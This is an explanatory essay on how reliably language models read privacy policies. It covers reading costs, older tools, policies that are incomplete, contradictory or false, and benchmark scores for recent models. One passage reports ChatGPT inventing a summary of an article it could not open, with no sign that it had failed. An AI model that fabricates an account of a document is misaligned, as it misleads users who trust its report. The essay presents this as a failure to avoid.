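# Language models as readers of privacy policies: reliability, the cost of errors and what users are owed

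## Why people do not read privacy policies and what automated readers do

A privacy policy describes what personal data a company or public body collects, how it uses and protects the data, and who else receives it. Few people who accept a policy have read it. Automated readers are programs that label a policy's passages, answer questions about it or summarise it. Such programs have existed for more than twenty years, but now anyone with a chatbot has one. A language model (the software behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which takes in text and writes text in reply) will attempt all of these tasks on request, for almost any policy. How far a person can rely on the result depends on the policy as much as on the model.

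### What the documents are for

Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, their review of 290 papers on privacy documents, that privacy laws commonly require companies to publish such disclosures. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a computer science term for a review that organises research in a field.) The documents have different legal roles on the two sides of the Atlantic.

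Privacy policies are mandatory disclosures in the European Union because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, requires companies to handle personal data transparently and tell people what they do with it. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) traces these duties to Articles 5, 12 and 13. A company that publishes a policy still needs one of the legal bases in Article 6, such as consent or a legal obligation, to process the data lawfully.

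The United States took another route, known as "notice and choice", in which companies disclose their practices and consumers choose whether to deal with them. *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (McDonald and Cranor, 2008) traces this approach to the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, feared that legislation would stifle the young internet and backed self-regulation by industry. A report that the FTC commissioned in 1998 found that 92% of US commercial websites collected data and only 14% gave comprehensive notice of what they did with it. Posting a policy was voluntary, but the FTC could pursue a company for deception if it violated a policy it had posted. The agency even acted against Cartmanager, a maker of shopping-cart software that had no policy of its own, for renting out customer lists when its clients had promised their customers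 not to sell such data. State laws, above all the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), have since added compulsory notices and rights.

An unread privacy policy can still be useful as a disclosure, because a regulator can hold the company to it. Notice and choice, however, relies on people reading policies and switching to other companies when they dislike the terms. When almost nobody does this, market pressure on the terms fails.

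People also look in privacy policies for their legal rights and how to use them. Birrell, Rodolitz and colleagues (2023), in another review titled *SoK*, sorted the rights in 25 privacy laws from around the world. Three of those rights come up constantly in work on automated readers. The right of access lets people learn what data a company holds about them and get a copy. The right to deletion lets them have the company erase that data, subject to exceptions. The right to opt out lets them stop certain uses of the data, such as its sale or its sharing for advertising. The details vary by law, and only 11 of the 25 laws include a right of access.

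### What reading would cost

McDonald and Cranor produced the classic estimate of what it would cost Americans to read privacy policies. They looked at the policies of the 75 most popular websites, which ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, and used 2,514 words as the typical length. A policy that long takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a normal rate for someone with a high-school education. From web-traffic data, they estimated that an average American visited 1,462 different sites a year, so reading each policy once would take 244 hours. (They give 201 hours in their conclusion, but their inputs yield 244.) They then valued time at work at twice the average wage and time at home at a quarter of it, and multiplied by 221 million internet users to get a total of $781 billion a year. By comparison, companies spent about $21 billion on all online advertising in the United States in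 2007.

The dollar figure is less certain than the hours. Nearly four fifths of it comes from reading at work, so it depends on the assumption that an hour there costs twice the wage. The hours are also debatable, since McDonald and Cranor concede that a person who worries only about credit-card theft could skip every site that takes no card numbers. Skimming, however, saves less time than one might hope. In their online study, 212 people took about six minutes to find a company's street address in the last few lines of a policy, which comes to 154 hours a year across all sites.

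In recent counts, the length of privacy policies varies widely by type of company. Tao and colleagues collected 74 versions of the policies of leading AI companies up to August 2025 and found an average of 3,346 words, which would take a little over 13 minutes to read at McDonald and Cranor's reading speed. The average for general software in 2019 was 2,178 words. Cawley (2026), in *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*, reports a longer reading time for the leading AI services. Online shops have shorter policies. *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026) reports an average of about 1,943 words across 91 policies, which range from 19 to 11,761 words. According to *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025), the median US bank's policies total 769 words, but those of the largest banks total 4,017.

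Big companies tend to write the long privacy policies, and they are the companies people deal with most, so "the average privacy policy" is not a very useful idea. *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?*, from the Australian consumer organisation CHOICE, describes a study in which the policies participants encountered in a single day averaged 13,323 words, or about 56 minutes of reading each. Microsoft's was over 90,000 words. The size of the companies may be part of the reason the average was so high.

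The policies are also hard to read. Tao and colleagues applied the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts the length of words and sentences into a US school grade, to AI companies' policies in 2025. The median was 15.7, well above grade 12, the last year of high school.

*Let's Measure the Elephant in the Room* (Zhao, Melnychuk and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch in which fewer than 7% of consumers read such agreements. Web logs are better evidence than surveys, because people overstate their diligence. *Does anyone read privacy notices*, by the law firm Linklaters, compares the estimated reading time of British public bodies' notices with how long people who opened the page stayed on it. The British Library's notice would take 684 seconds to read, and visitors stayed for 76. For the Information Commissioner, who enforces data-protection law in the UK, the figures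 were 920 and 162. At the Natural History Museum, whose notice is 216 words long, both figures were 43 seconds, so people will apparently read a notice that takes under a minute.

Skipping the rest is reasonable for any one person. The reading takes ten minutes or more, the terms are not negotiable, and many services have no close substitute (McDonald and Cranor's example is Wikipedia).

### Three jobs for an automated reader

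An automated reader can do three things with a sentence like this invented one from an online shop's privacy policy: "We may share your email address and purchase history with advertising partners unless you opt out in your account settings."

| Job | The request | A correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Which practices does this passage describe? | Sharing with third parties; user choice. Data: contact details, purchases. Purpose: advertising. |
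| Answering questions | Can I stop the shop from giving my email address to advertisers? | Yes, by opting out in the account settings. |
| Summarising | What are the main points? | The shop may pass your email address and purchases to advertisers unless you opt out. |

Labelling is the easiest of these to test, since the labels come from a fixed list and a researcher can compare them with a lawyer's. But the right label can depend on text elsewhere in the policy. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Legalese*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to label 10,000 website policies. In one of their examples, the model labelled the phrase "browser plug-in types and versions" as device information that the company or its contractors collect automatically. Who collects the data, and how, is stated only in the sentence that introduces the list. In another example, a company defined "optional information"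 in one section and explained what it did with it in a different section, so a program that read one section at a time could not have labelled the second passage fully.

A policy may not contain the answer to a reader's question. If someone asks whether the invented shop sells personal data, the sentence does not settle it, since sharing need not involve payment. If the rest of the policy does not address sales, a good tool should decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Summaries are the hardest to grade because they have to leave things out and no single version is correct. A summary that dropped the words after "unless" would still describe the sharing accurately, but it would not help someone who wanted to stop it.

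### Precision, recall and F1

Most tests of automated readers measure performance with three numbers. Suppose a policy contains 10 statements about users' rights, and a tool lists 8 of them plus 2 that are not in the policy.

- Precision is the share of what the tool reports that is really there: 8 out of 10, or 0.8.
- Recall is the share of what is really there that the tool reports: again 8 out of 10, or 0.8.
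- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is also 0.8.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a tool cannot get a high F1 by doing well on one measure and badly on the other. But F1 doesn't show which measure is low. If a policy has 10 statements to find, a tool that lists 5 of them and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, while a tool that lists 20 statements, including all 10, has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. Both get an F1 of 0.67.

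If the policy is accurate, the short list leaves out five rights that the user has (missed rights). The long list includes ten rights or protections that the user does not have (false assurances).

### The tools that came before

The first automated readers processed a coded version of a privacy policy rather than its prose. Websites published this version under a standard called the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). Privacy Bird, an early tool that used P3P, compared the code with settings the user had chosen and showed a warning in traffic-light colours. It worked only on websites that had published the code, and most never did. Demand was also weak. McDonald and Cranor observed in 2008 that most users had not heard of P3P, although popular browsers supported it. The standard is now obsolete.

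ToS;DR, short for "Terms of Service; Didn't Read", uses volunteers instead of code. They read the terms of well-known services, grade them and list the good and bad points in green, yellow and red. Volunteers' time is limited, so an obscure online shop is unlikely to be covered. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2026), in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, count scale and keeping up with change among the weaknesses of such projects.

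Polisis, from 2018, analysed the text of the policy itself. It used classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) trained on OPP-115, a set of 115 website policies that legally trained annotators had labelled by hand in 2016. A companion chatbot, PriBot, took a question in plain English, ranked segments of the policy by how well they seemed to answer it and returned the best ones. This was an advance, but PriBot's answers were quotations, and someone who could not understand the policy might not understand an extract from it either. Zhao and colleagues add that ordinary users of such tools would have had to learn the internal categories and set up the software themselves.

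Claudette used a support vector machine, an older type of statistical classifier, to check policies against the GDPR, and its makers reported that none of the policies they analysed met the requirements. That is useful to a lawyer or regulator. But Freiberger and colleagues point out that a layperson cannot learn from a compliance score of, say, 75% what will happen to their data, and that a company can comply fully and still share data in ways a user would refuse.

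All of these tools needed somebody to write code, grade services or label training data first. Labelling was slow and expensive, which limited both the amount of labelled data and the detail of the labels. Tang and colleagues mention an earlier scheme with 15 categories of personal data, while theirs has 237 descriptors. They gave GPT-5.1 written instructions and a few worked examples instead of training a classifier on thousands of labelled passages. A language model can also rephrase a clause or explain it again more simply, which PriBot could not do.

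Language models have revived the idea behind P3P. Zhao and colleagues built PoliAnalyzer, which uses a language model to translate a policy into formal code, the work that websites would not do. A separate logic program then compares the code with the user's preferences. In the policies of 100 of the most visited websites, only 4.8% of segments conflicted with the preferences tested, which would leave a person far less to read. Pan and colleagues also list machine-readable formats among the ideas worth revisiting.

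This flexibility introduced a new kind of error. PriBot could pick the wrong passage, but the passage was always in the policy. A language model writes new sentences and may state as fact something the policy does not support, an error called hallucination.

### An ordinary habit

Having a chatbot read the small print is now standard consumer advice. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *I stopped reading the fine print myself after discovering this overlooked ChatGPT trick* recommended it for long documents such as manuals and white papers. Auckland University of Technology's *Can gen AI be a privacy expert?* suggests chatbots to New Zealanders, only 2% of whom always read privacy policies, according to a 2020 press report. Two of the university's researchers had compared how chatbots and people read the privacy statements of 15 busy websites, and put the chatbots' accuracy at up to 85%. AI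 companies also encourage the habit. According to Tao and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both offer AI help with searching and understanding their own sprawling documents.

No survey seems to have measured how many people use chatbots to read privacy policies. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February about their use of chatbots, and found that 13% got news from them and one in ten used them for emotional support. Many people evidently trust chatbots with matters more personal than a shop's privacy policy, but neither figure can be used to estimate how many use them to read one.

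The most detailed advice is in Kiplinger's *I Let AI Read Privacy Policies for Me. Here's What I Learned*, by the personal-finance writer Rachael Green. She gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity links to several policies and asked for summaries. She found the summaries vague but good enough to show where to look. Perplexity stated in its policy that it does not "sell" or "share" personal information as the CCPA defines those words. The AI summary mentioned advertising, so Green searched the full text for that word and found a section on what the company "discloses" to advertisers and other third parties. A search for "sell" or "share" would have missed it. She recommends checking a chatbot's claims about a policy against the policy itself.

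## Missing, vague and untrue text in the policies a model reads

Green recommends checking a chatbot's claims against the policy. This exposes the chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't help if the policy leaves out the answer, contradicts itself or is false, or if the user doesn't know that the chatbot received only half of the text. These problems can arise even when the chatbot makes no mistakes, and a better model will fix few of them.

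### Finding the documents

Bellack (2026), in *Practical transparency #2*, gives reasons to doubt that a company's privacy policy is one document and that a program can find it, both of which people assume when they ask a chatbot about the policy. The Transparency Hub, a Harvard project that collects platforms' rules, covers 671 companies and 134 types of document, and 99 of those types occur only once. These include terms of service and community guidelines, so the figures overstate the problem for privacy policies alone. The Open Terms Archive, a similar European project, has a tidier scheme but still uses 44 types.

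The web addresses of policies follow no pattern, even within one company. Facebook and WhatsApp keep their terms in a "legal" folder, while Instagram, which has the same owner, keeps its terms in a help centre under a long string of digits. A program searching for YouTube's rules could easily land on a glossy page called "Our policies" that contains no official policies. Bellack notes that European and Californian law set only general requirements, such as a duty to "conspicuously post" a privacy policy.

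To remedy this, Bellack proposes that every site keep a small text file called rules.txt in the same place, listing the name and address of each of its rules documents. The file is modelled on robots.txt, which sites use to ask search engines to stay out of certain pages. Aaron Massey proposed a similar file, policies.txt, in 2013. Mike West of Google proposed a standard address for terms and privacy policies in 2023, and Nick Sullivan and colleagues proposed privacy.txt in 2024. None of these caught on, and Bellack suspects that each was too specific. Bellack hopes that a file for all kinds of rules would unite privacy, legal and governance advocates behind one proposal.

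That may be optimistic, given what happened to P3P, but rules.txt would take a company much less work, since it needs only a few lines that an intern could write. Demand is also stronger now that so many people have a program that could use the file. The weakness is that publishing the file would be voluntary, and a company that wants to keep its terms obscure has no reason to do it.

A tool also can't tell from a list of addresses which text applies to the person asking. Many companies publish different versions for different countries, or put the rights of Californians in a separate section near the end. *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026) calls this practice "jurisdiction-siloed disclosure". A tool that reads only the general part may miss a Californian's right to opt out. If it uses the Californian section to answer someone in Ohio, it may wrongly indicate that the person has that right.

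A model may receive only part of a policy even when a tool fetches the right page. Some sites keep sections collapsed until a visitor clicks on them, or load the text with a script after the page has opened. A tool that downloads only the initial page then gets headings with little text under them.

### Sites that refuse AI tools

Some sites block AI tools altogether. The Verge reported in October 2026 that well-known websites were blocking several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on the web for a person), including Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Dots. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026), Yelp admits only agents with a paid data licence, and Delta Air Lines stops agents from booking tickets. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Amazon said that Muse's "continued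 access" violated its site policies. More companies have since restricted agents. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like ‘complete anarchy’* (2026) describes online businesses such as eBay "cobbling together" policies against agents, and users finding ways around them.

These companies object to agents that shop, book or move money, but none seems to have objected to a program reading its privacy policy. The usual method of blocking does not distinguish between the two. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, explains that robots.txt works on the crawlers that gather training data or build search indexes, but most programs that fetch a page at a user's request ignore it. To keep those programs out, a site has to refuse them at the server, which recognises each program by the name it gives and returns an error. This also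 blocks access to the privacy policy unless the site makes an exception.

Some sites block AI tools without their owners' knowledge. Fox advises owners to check whether their hosting company or another department has set up a block. Parvez (2026) adds in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that security systems can mistake agents for scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk.

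Nobody seems to have counted how many privacy policies chatbots can't read because sites block them. The nearest figure comes from Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools. Its September 2026 article, *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, reports that nearly four in ten of the world's top sites are closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. The programs that fetch pages for users mostly ignore that file, so the figure isn't the share of policies that a chatbot can't open. Blocking matters more when a chatbot answers from a search index, because a site that blocks the index's crawler may be missing from it. Sites sometimes do this by accident. Fox points out that blocking Google's crawler also blocks Brave, the search engine that Claude uses. An index also relies on stored copies, so the answer may describe a policy that the company has since replaced.

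A person can easily get around most of this by opening the policy in a browser, unfolding every section and pasting the text into the chat. But they have to know that the tool failed, and it may not report the failure. Willison's *10 items tagged “robots-txt”* describes a case in which someone gave ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4o, a link to an article in The Verge, which had barred ChatGPT from its site. ChatGPT replied with an entirely invented summary of the article. Willison argues that it should have said it could not open the page.

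That example involved an older model and a news story, but the same error would be harder to spot with a privacy policy, because privacy policies resemble each other far more than news stories do. A model trained on thousands of them could invent a summary of a shop's policy that was plausible throughout and mostly right, so the user would have no reason to suspect it. Asking the model to quote the sentence behind each claim, then searching the page for that sentence, would expose the invention.

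### Policies that leave out the answer

Even when a model receives the whole text of a policy, the text may not contain what the user wants to know. The clearest evidence comes from Pałka and colleagues (2025), in *Make Privacy Policies Longer and Appoint LLM Readers*. They wrote a mock privacy policy that was meant to be complete and unambiguous, and asked GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, nine questions that a consumer might have about it. GPT-4 answered six faultlessly. When they asked it the same questions about the policies of five real food-delivery companies, only 9 of the 45 answers were correct.

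If GPT-4 had done as well on the real policies as on the mock one, about 30 of the 45 answers would have been right. The model and questions were the same, so most of the shortfall must come from the documents. But missing information may not explain all of it. Pałka and colleagues wrote the mock policy with this kind of reading in mind, while a real policy can contain an answer that is hard to find or piece together.

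A count of correct answers also doesn't show how the other 36 failed, which matters a great deal to a user. When the policy doesn't address a question, a confident guess can do harm, while declining to answer does not.

The test was small, with nine questions and one type of business, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with a newer model. A current model would probably do better on the three questions about the mock policy that GPT-4 answered poorly, and find more of the information in the real policies. But no model can tell from a policy which companies receive a customer's address if the delivery firm left that out.

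Vague wording has a similar effect. The invented shop in the earlier example "may" share a customer's email address with advertising partners, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it does. A tool that changes "may share" to "shares" overstates the policy, but if it keeps "may", the user still won't know whether the shop shares the address. Help Net Security's *LLM privacy policies keep getting longer, denser, and nearly impossible to decode* describes a study that found widespread use of "may" and "might" in AI companies' own policies, which leaves readers unable to tell when a practice applies or how often it occurs. This affects people who ask a chatbot about privacy, because their questions go to one of these companies.

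Lawyers sometimes write "may" to be evasive, but they also use it because one policy often has to cover many products and millions of users, and a practice might apply to some of them and not others. Brackin cites Belcheva and colleagues (2023), who found that policies were becoming vaguer and using more "pacifying phrases". A short summary can easily keep a soothing sentence and drop a vague one, because only the soothing one makes a clear point.

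### Should the law require longer policies?

Pałka and colleagues conclude that data-protection law should require companies to publish clearly drafted and fully comprehensive policies, and that people should have language models read them. As long as only humans read policies, they argue, a policy that describes a company's data processing precisely will be too long for anyone to read, a trade-off that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the "transparency paradox" in 2011. They argue that language models remove this trade-off because a person can ask a question and get an answer drawn from a document of any length. Their proposal conflicts with the current wording of Article 12 of the GDPR, which requires companies to provide information in a "concise" form.

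Longer policies would do almost no harm to most people who have no language model to read them or don't want to use one. If a typical policy grew from 2,500 words to 10,000, the time to read it at McDonald and Cranor's speed would rise from 10 minutes to 40, but hardly anyone spends the 10 minutes now. These people might even gain a little, because journalists, regulators and consumer groups would have more to work with.

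But a person who opens a longer policy to find one fact, such as an address for complaints, would have four times as much text to search. And a rule that replaced short notices like the Natural History Museum's with long ones would remove the only kind that people seem to read without help.

Requiring both a short notice for people and a complete policy for machines would meet most of this objection. But the two documents could disagree, and companies would have a strong incentive to put the reassuring sentences in the short one. The law would have to forbid the short notice from promising more than the long policy provides, and specify which one applies when they conflict. It would also have to stop companies from blocking the tools that read the long policy, which would be too long for people to read themselves.

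With those additions the proposal seems sound, but a complete policy can still be inaccurate. A company can write 10,000 precise words about how it handles data and get the facts wrong, or contradict itself a few pages later.

A 10,000-word privacy policy can describe a company's data handling in precise terms and still be wrong, or contradict itself a few pages later.

### Policies that contradict themselves

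Brackin looked for "privacy washing", which the paper defines as making a commitment in a privacy policy and describing a practice elsewhere in the same policy that undermines it. The two statements need not be logical opposites. For example, a company may write "we do not sell your personal information" in one section and describe passing identifiers to advertising partners in another. The company may be able to defend each statement separately, but someone who read only the first would be misled.

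To find such pairs, Brackin had three small language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google split 123 companies' privacy policies, collected in January 2026, into single statements. A statement counted if at least two of the models had extracted it. This produced 2,028 commitments and 4,033 practices. Pairing each company's commitments with its own practices gave 95,585 combinations, nearly all irrelevant. Automatic filters removed pairs about different actors or different stages of data handling, and another program scored the rest for signs of contradiction. The same three models then judged 293 pairs by majority vote and confirmed 32 contradictions, at 15 of the 123 companies (12.2%).

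Some of the examples are striking:

- Notion, which makes note-taking software, states that it does not disclose user information to advertise third-party products through its services. It also states that it discloses online identifiers through advertising services in a way that may count as a sale or sharing under the CCPA.
- Walmart states that it does not give third parties its records of who agreed to receive text messages, for their marketing. Elsewhere it states that it discloses all categories of personal information to certain third parties.
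- Microsoft states that it uses personal data in the least identifiable form necessary, and also that it stores some data with unique identifiers in order to recognise individual users.

A lawyer for any of these companies could probably defend its wording. Notion's commitment, for instance, could concern advertisements inside its own product and the disclosure advertising elsewhere. But the Federal Trade Commission judges deception by the "net impression" a statement creates, so a sentence can be technically true and still mislead.

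The percentages need more caution than the examples. No independent legal expert has checked the panel's verdicts, and only 12 of the 32 were unanimous. Brackin reviewed every confirmed pair and found no clear errors, but knew what the panel had decided. In some cases, including ones from Duolingo and Uber, the panel treated a promise about one product or group of users as contradicting a general statement about the whole company, although its instructions excluded contradictions between different products. Brackin describes the rates as lower bounds because the filters discard so many pairs, but this holds only if most of the confirmed contradictions are real.

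Brackin ran the same kind of search on the OPP-115 policies, collected in 2015, and found contradictions at 36.5% of companies. The two runs used different filters, so comparing them doesn't show whether policies have improved. A later run with matching filters, different models and a broader search gave 20.3% for the 2026 policies and 40.9% for the older ones. The gap remained, but neither set of companies is a random sample.

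Brackin suggests that many contradictions are accidental. When the CCPA required companies to disclose whether they sell data, some added "we do not sell" to policies that already described sharing it with advertisers. A sale under the CCPA need not involve money, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that applied this definition to its use of third-party trackers.

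An automated reader may find only one of the two conflicting statements. Many tools use retrieval, in which they search the policy for relevant passages and have the model answer from those alone. A search prompted by a question about selling data will find the sentence containing "sell" but may miss the one about advertising partners, which is how Green nearly missed the disclosure in Perplexity's policy. A model that has the whole text can report both statements and, if it notices the conflict, point it out.

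Vague policies are less likely to be flagged in a search like this one. The panel's instructions excluded practices that a hedged commitment already allowed, and a company can't contradict a promise it hasn't made. If nothing is flagged, that may mean only that the company avoided making commitments.

### Policies that misdescribe the company

A policy can be complete, clear and consistent but still false. Reading it can't reveal this, so researchers have to compare the text with what the company does. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) made this comparison for 998 websites, of which 602 were subject to the CCPA. Language models scored 933 privacy policies against the law's requirements, and the scores agreed with human labels 97% of the time. Separately, an automated browser in California visited each site's homepage in mid-2025 and recorded its cookies, which are small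 files that a site stores in a visitor's browser. "Targeting" cookies are the ones used for advertising.

Sites subject to the CCPA were more likely than other sites to describe a way to opt out (77% against 57%), a right of access (85% against 68%) and a right to deletion (86% against 69%). Yet 43% of the sites outside the law also mentioned the CCPA. A tool that took such a mention at face value could wrongly tell a user that the CCPA gives them a legal right against that company.

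The sites' behaviour often did not match their policies. The browser made some of its visits with Global Privacy Control switched on, a setting that tells every site not to sell or share the visitor's data. Businesses covered by the CCPA must honour it. Among the covered sites whose policies claimed to do so, 39% set no fewer targeting cookies when they received the signal, and more than half reduced them by less than a fifth. 47% of these sites made no reduction in third-party targeting cookies. More than half of the covered sites that claimed not to sell personal data set third-party targeting cookies as soon as the page loaded.

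Dawoud and colleagues note that these patterns alone do not prove that anyone broke the law. The CCPA does not explicitly regulate the setting of cookies, and a site might set one and then tell the advertising company not to use the data, which would not be visible from the browser. However, a third-party cookie is often the first step in sharing data, and a 39% failure to respond to the signal is hard to explain by technicalities alone.

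Mobile apps have similar problems. Brackin cites PoliCheck, a 2020 study in which up to 42.4% of Android apps behaved inconsistently with their policies. Yet only 10.9% of papers on automated privacy policy analysis dealt with mismatches between policy and practice, according to a 2024 review that Brackin also cites. Most researchers test whether a tool interprets a policy correctly and assume that the policy is accurate.

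A faithful summary of an untrue policy can still mislead. Precision and recall measure how well a tool's answers match the policy, so a tool could score perfectly on both and still be wrong about what a site does. If asked whether the sites that claim to honour Global Privacy Control really do, such a tool would answer yes for every one, but at 39% of them the user would get just as many targeting cookies as before. Someone who trusted that answer might see no need for an ad blocker.

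A summary can mislead readers more than the policy itself does. Readers know that a company wrote its own privacy policy and may discount its claims. When a chatbot turns "we honour opt-out signals" into "the site honours opt-out signals", the company's claim about itself looks like a third party's finding. Keeping the attribution ("according to its policy, the site honours opt-out signals") adds three or four words and makes the sentence true.

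The health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in a California case over its handling of visitors' data. It had shared data about people's health-related browsing after they opted out, and its cookie banners falsely claimed to disable tracking. A chatbot that read those banners correctly would have wrongly told visitors that they could turn the tracking off.

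## Sorting policy passages into categories

A tool can misread even an accurate policy. Researchers have measured this mostly through labelling, the task of sorting a policy's passages into categories. In 2023 one team reported that GPT-4 did this with 97% accuracy. In 2026 another team tested two much newer models on policies from the same collection, and the best score was 79.4%. The later score is lower because the two teams set different tasks and marked the answers differently, not because the models got worse. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows what the task was and how the answers were marked.

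### How labelling works

The procedure has four steps.

1. The program splits the policy into segments, usually paragraphs, and keeps each list together with the sentence that introduces it.
2. It gives each segment one or more categories from a fixed list. "First-party collection" covers what the company itself collects and why, and "third-party sharing" covers what other companies receive.
3. It adds attributes, which are details such as the type of data and the purpose.
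4. Researchers compare the result with labels that people gave the same text.

If a test allows only one category per passage, a tool can label the sentence from the invented shop's policy as third-party sharing, miss the opt-out and still get full marks.

### How law students made OPP-115

The human labels usually come from OPP-115, which Wilson, Schaub and colleagues describe in *The Creation and Analysis of a Website Privacy Policy Corpus* (2016). They gathered 1,799 websites from popular Google searches in May 2015, sampled them across 15 sectors such as shopping and news, and kept only US companies with a policy in English. Privacy experts and legal scholars drew up ten categories, and ten law students labelled the policies. Three students read each policy independently, at an average of 72 minutes a reading, or about 414 hours for the whole set.

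The students marked 23,194 practices in 3,792 segments. This total counts a practice more than once if several students marked it.

| Category | What it covers | Practices marked | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party collection and use | What the company collects, how and why | 8,956 | 0.76 |
| Third-party sharing and collection | What other companies receive or collect | 5,230 | 0.76 |
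| Other | Introductions, contact details, anything else | 3,551 | 0.49 |
| User choice and control | Options open to users | 1,791 | 0.61 |
| Data security | How the company protects data | 1,009 | 0.67 |
| International and specific audiences | Terms for groups such as children or Californians | 941 | 0.87 |
| Access, editing and deletion | Whether and how users can see, change or erase data | 747 | 0.74 |
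| Policy change | How users learn of changes | 550 | 0.73 |
| Data retention | How long the company keeps data | 370 | 0.55 |
| Do Not Track | Whether the site honours this browser signal | 90 | 0.91 |

Kappa measures how much people agree beyond what chance would produce. The formula is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction matters for rare categories. If two students each put the Do Not Track label on 1% of segments and never labeled the same one, they would still agree on 98% of them.

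Agreement was highest for Do Not Track, where the name of the signal identifies the category, and lowest for data retention, apart from the catch-all "other". Wilson and colleagues caution that the usual rules of thumb for kappa do not apply here, because the students marked practices within segments rather than judging whole segments.

In their own tests, Wilson and colleagues combined the three law students' labels by counting a category as present in a segment if at least two students had found it there. They merged the attributes by majority vote, but about a third of the mergers had no majority, and they recorded those values as "unspecified". The students also used "unspecified" when a policy was silent, so in the merged labels it can mean either that the policy gave no answer or that the students did not agree on one.

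### Two language models against six older tools

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*, published in July 2026, Aryal, Saha and colleagues made a broad comparison of older tools with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they considered the companies' best public models in January 2026. They gave each model two prompts for each task. The simple prompt, which represented a user without expertise, stated the task and the answer format. The detailed prompt added definitions and rules, many of them from the papers that introduced the older tools.

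The labelling test used ten OPP-115 policies from popular websites. The models were given one whole policy at a time and had to find every passage on first-party collection or third-party sharing and fill in its attributes. The other tasks used the policies of ten leading free Android apps, including ChatGPT, TikTok, WhatsApp and Temu. The table gives F1 scores for the first four tasks and precision for the last two, all in percent.

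| Task | Gemini, simple prompt | Gemini, detailed | GPT, simple | GPT, detailed | Older tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPP-115 labels | 79.4 | 77.5 | 70.2 | 74.0 | none tested |
| GDPR completeness, Article 13 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 92.0 | 48.0 (AutoCompliance) |
| GDPR completeness, Articles 13 and 14 | 79.1 | 89.9 | 60.4 | 89.4 | 68.7 (PolicyChecker) |
| Tallying practices across policies | 86.3 | 81.0 | 86.7 | 88.2 | 67.1 (PoliGraph) |
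| Terms that depart from the CCPA's | 76.6 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 (PoliGraph) |
| Contradictions | 17.1 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 26.3 | 0 (PolicyLint) |

The remaining two tools, Purpliance and PolicyPulse, break sentences down into who does what, with which data and for what purpose. In a sample from all ten app policies, the best combination of model and prompt had precision 16 percentage points higher than Purpliance and 33 points higher than PolicyPulse.

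On the OPP-115 labels, Gemini with the simple prompt had a precision of 81.8% and a recall of 77.1%. GPT was about as precise but missed more, with a recall of 62% to 67%. Both models did better on third-party sharing (best F1 84.9%) than on first-party collection (best F1 74.5%). Aryal and colleagues suggest that companies tend to describe sharing openly in its own section but scatter remarks about collection throughout the policy. A line about contacting customer support, for instance, may mention that the company will ask for device information.

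Checking GDPR completeness means deciding whether a policy contains the disclosures the law requires. The models did well here partly because they could handle indirect wording. One policy stated that the company verifies people's identity before giving them access to their data. AutoCompliance did not identify this as granting access, but the language models did.

The figures for this task also show why accuracy can overstate how well a tool performs. AutoCompliance had an accuracy of 78% but an F1 of 48%. Those scores are consistent only if about a quarter of the items were positives, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 75% of the time.

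Contradictions were much harder to identify. PolicyLint reported five, all false alarms in the clothing retailer Shein's policy. The four combinations of model and prompt reported 126 between them, of which the researchers accepted 22. GPT with the simple prompt reported 44, of which 4 were correct. One false alarm from a simple prompt involved WhatsApp's policy, which names an Irish company as the provider for European users and an American one as the contact for privacy questions.

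The detailed prompt defined a contradiction, and precision rose to about a quarter for both models, which still leaves a user with about three false alarms for every real contradiction. The 22 accepted reports covered 18 different contradictions. Of these, 15 appeared under only one combination of model and prompt, so there are probably others that no combination found.

Even some of the contradictions that Aryal and colleagues accepted are debatable. TikTok's policy rules out selling or sharing personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which means advertising based on what people do on other companies' sites and services. Elsewhere it describes sharing information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. They accepted this pair because the second statement might cover what the first rules out, but TikTok's lawyers could reply that much advertising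 isn't cross-context.

### What the prompt changes

Definitions helped most where the task depended on fine legal distinctions. The task in PolicyChecker is to separate disclosures the law always requires from those it requires only in some circumstances, such as naming recipients if the company shares data. GPT's F1 on this task was 60.4% with the simple prompt, worse than the older tool, and 89.4% with the detailed one.

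More detailed prompts did not always help. They slightly lowered Gemini's score on the OPP-115 labels, and on PolicyPulse's task they cut GPT's precision in the sample from 88.1% to 65.0%. Adding a worked example to the detailed prompt for contradictions made no clear difference.

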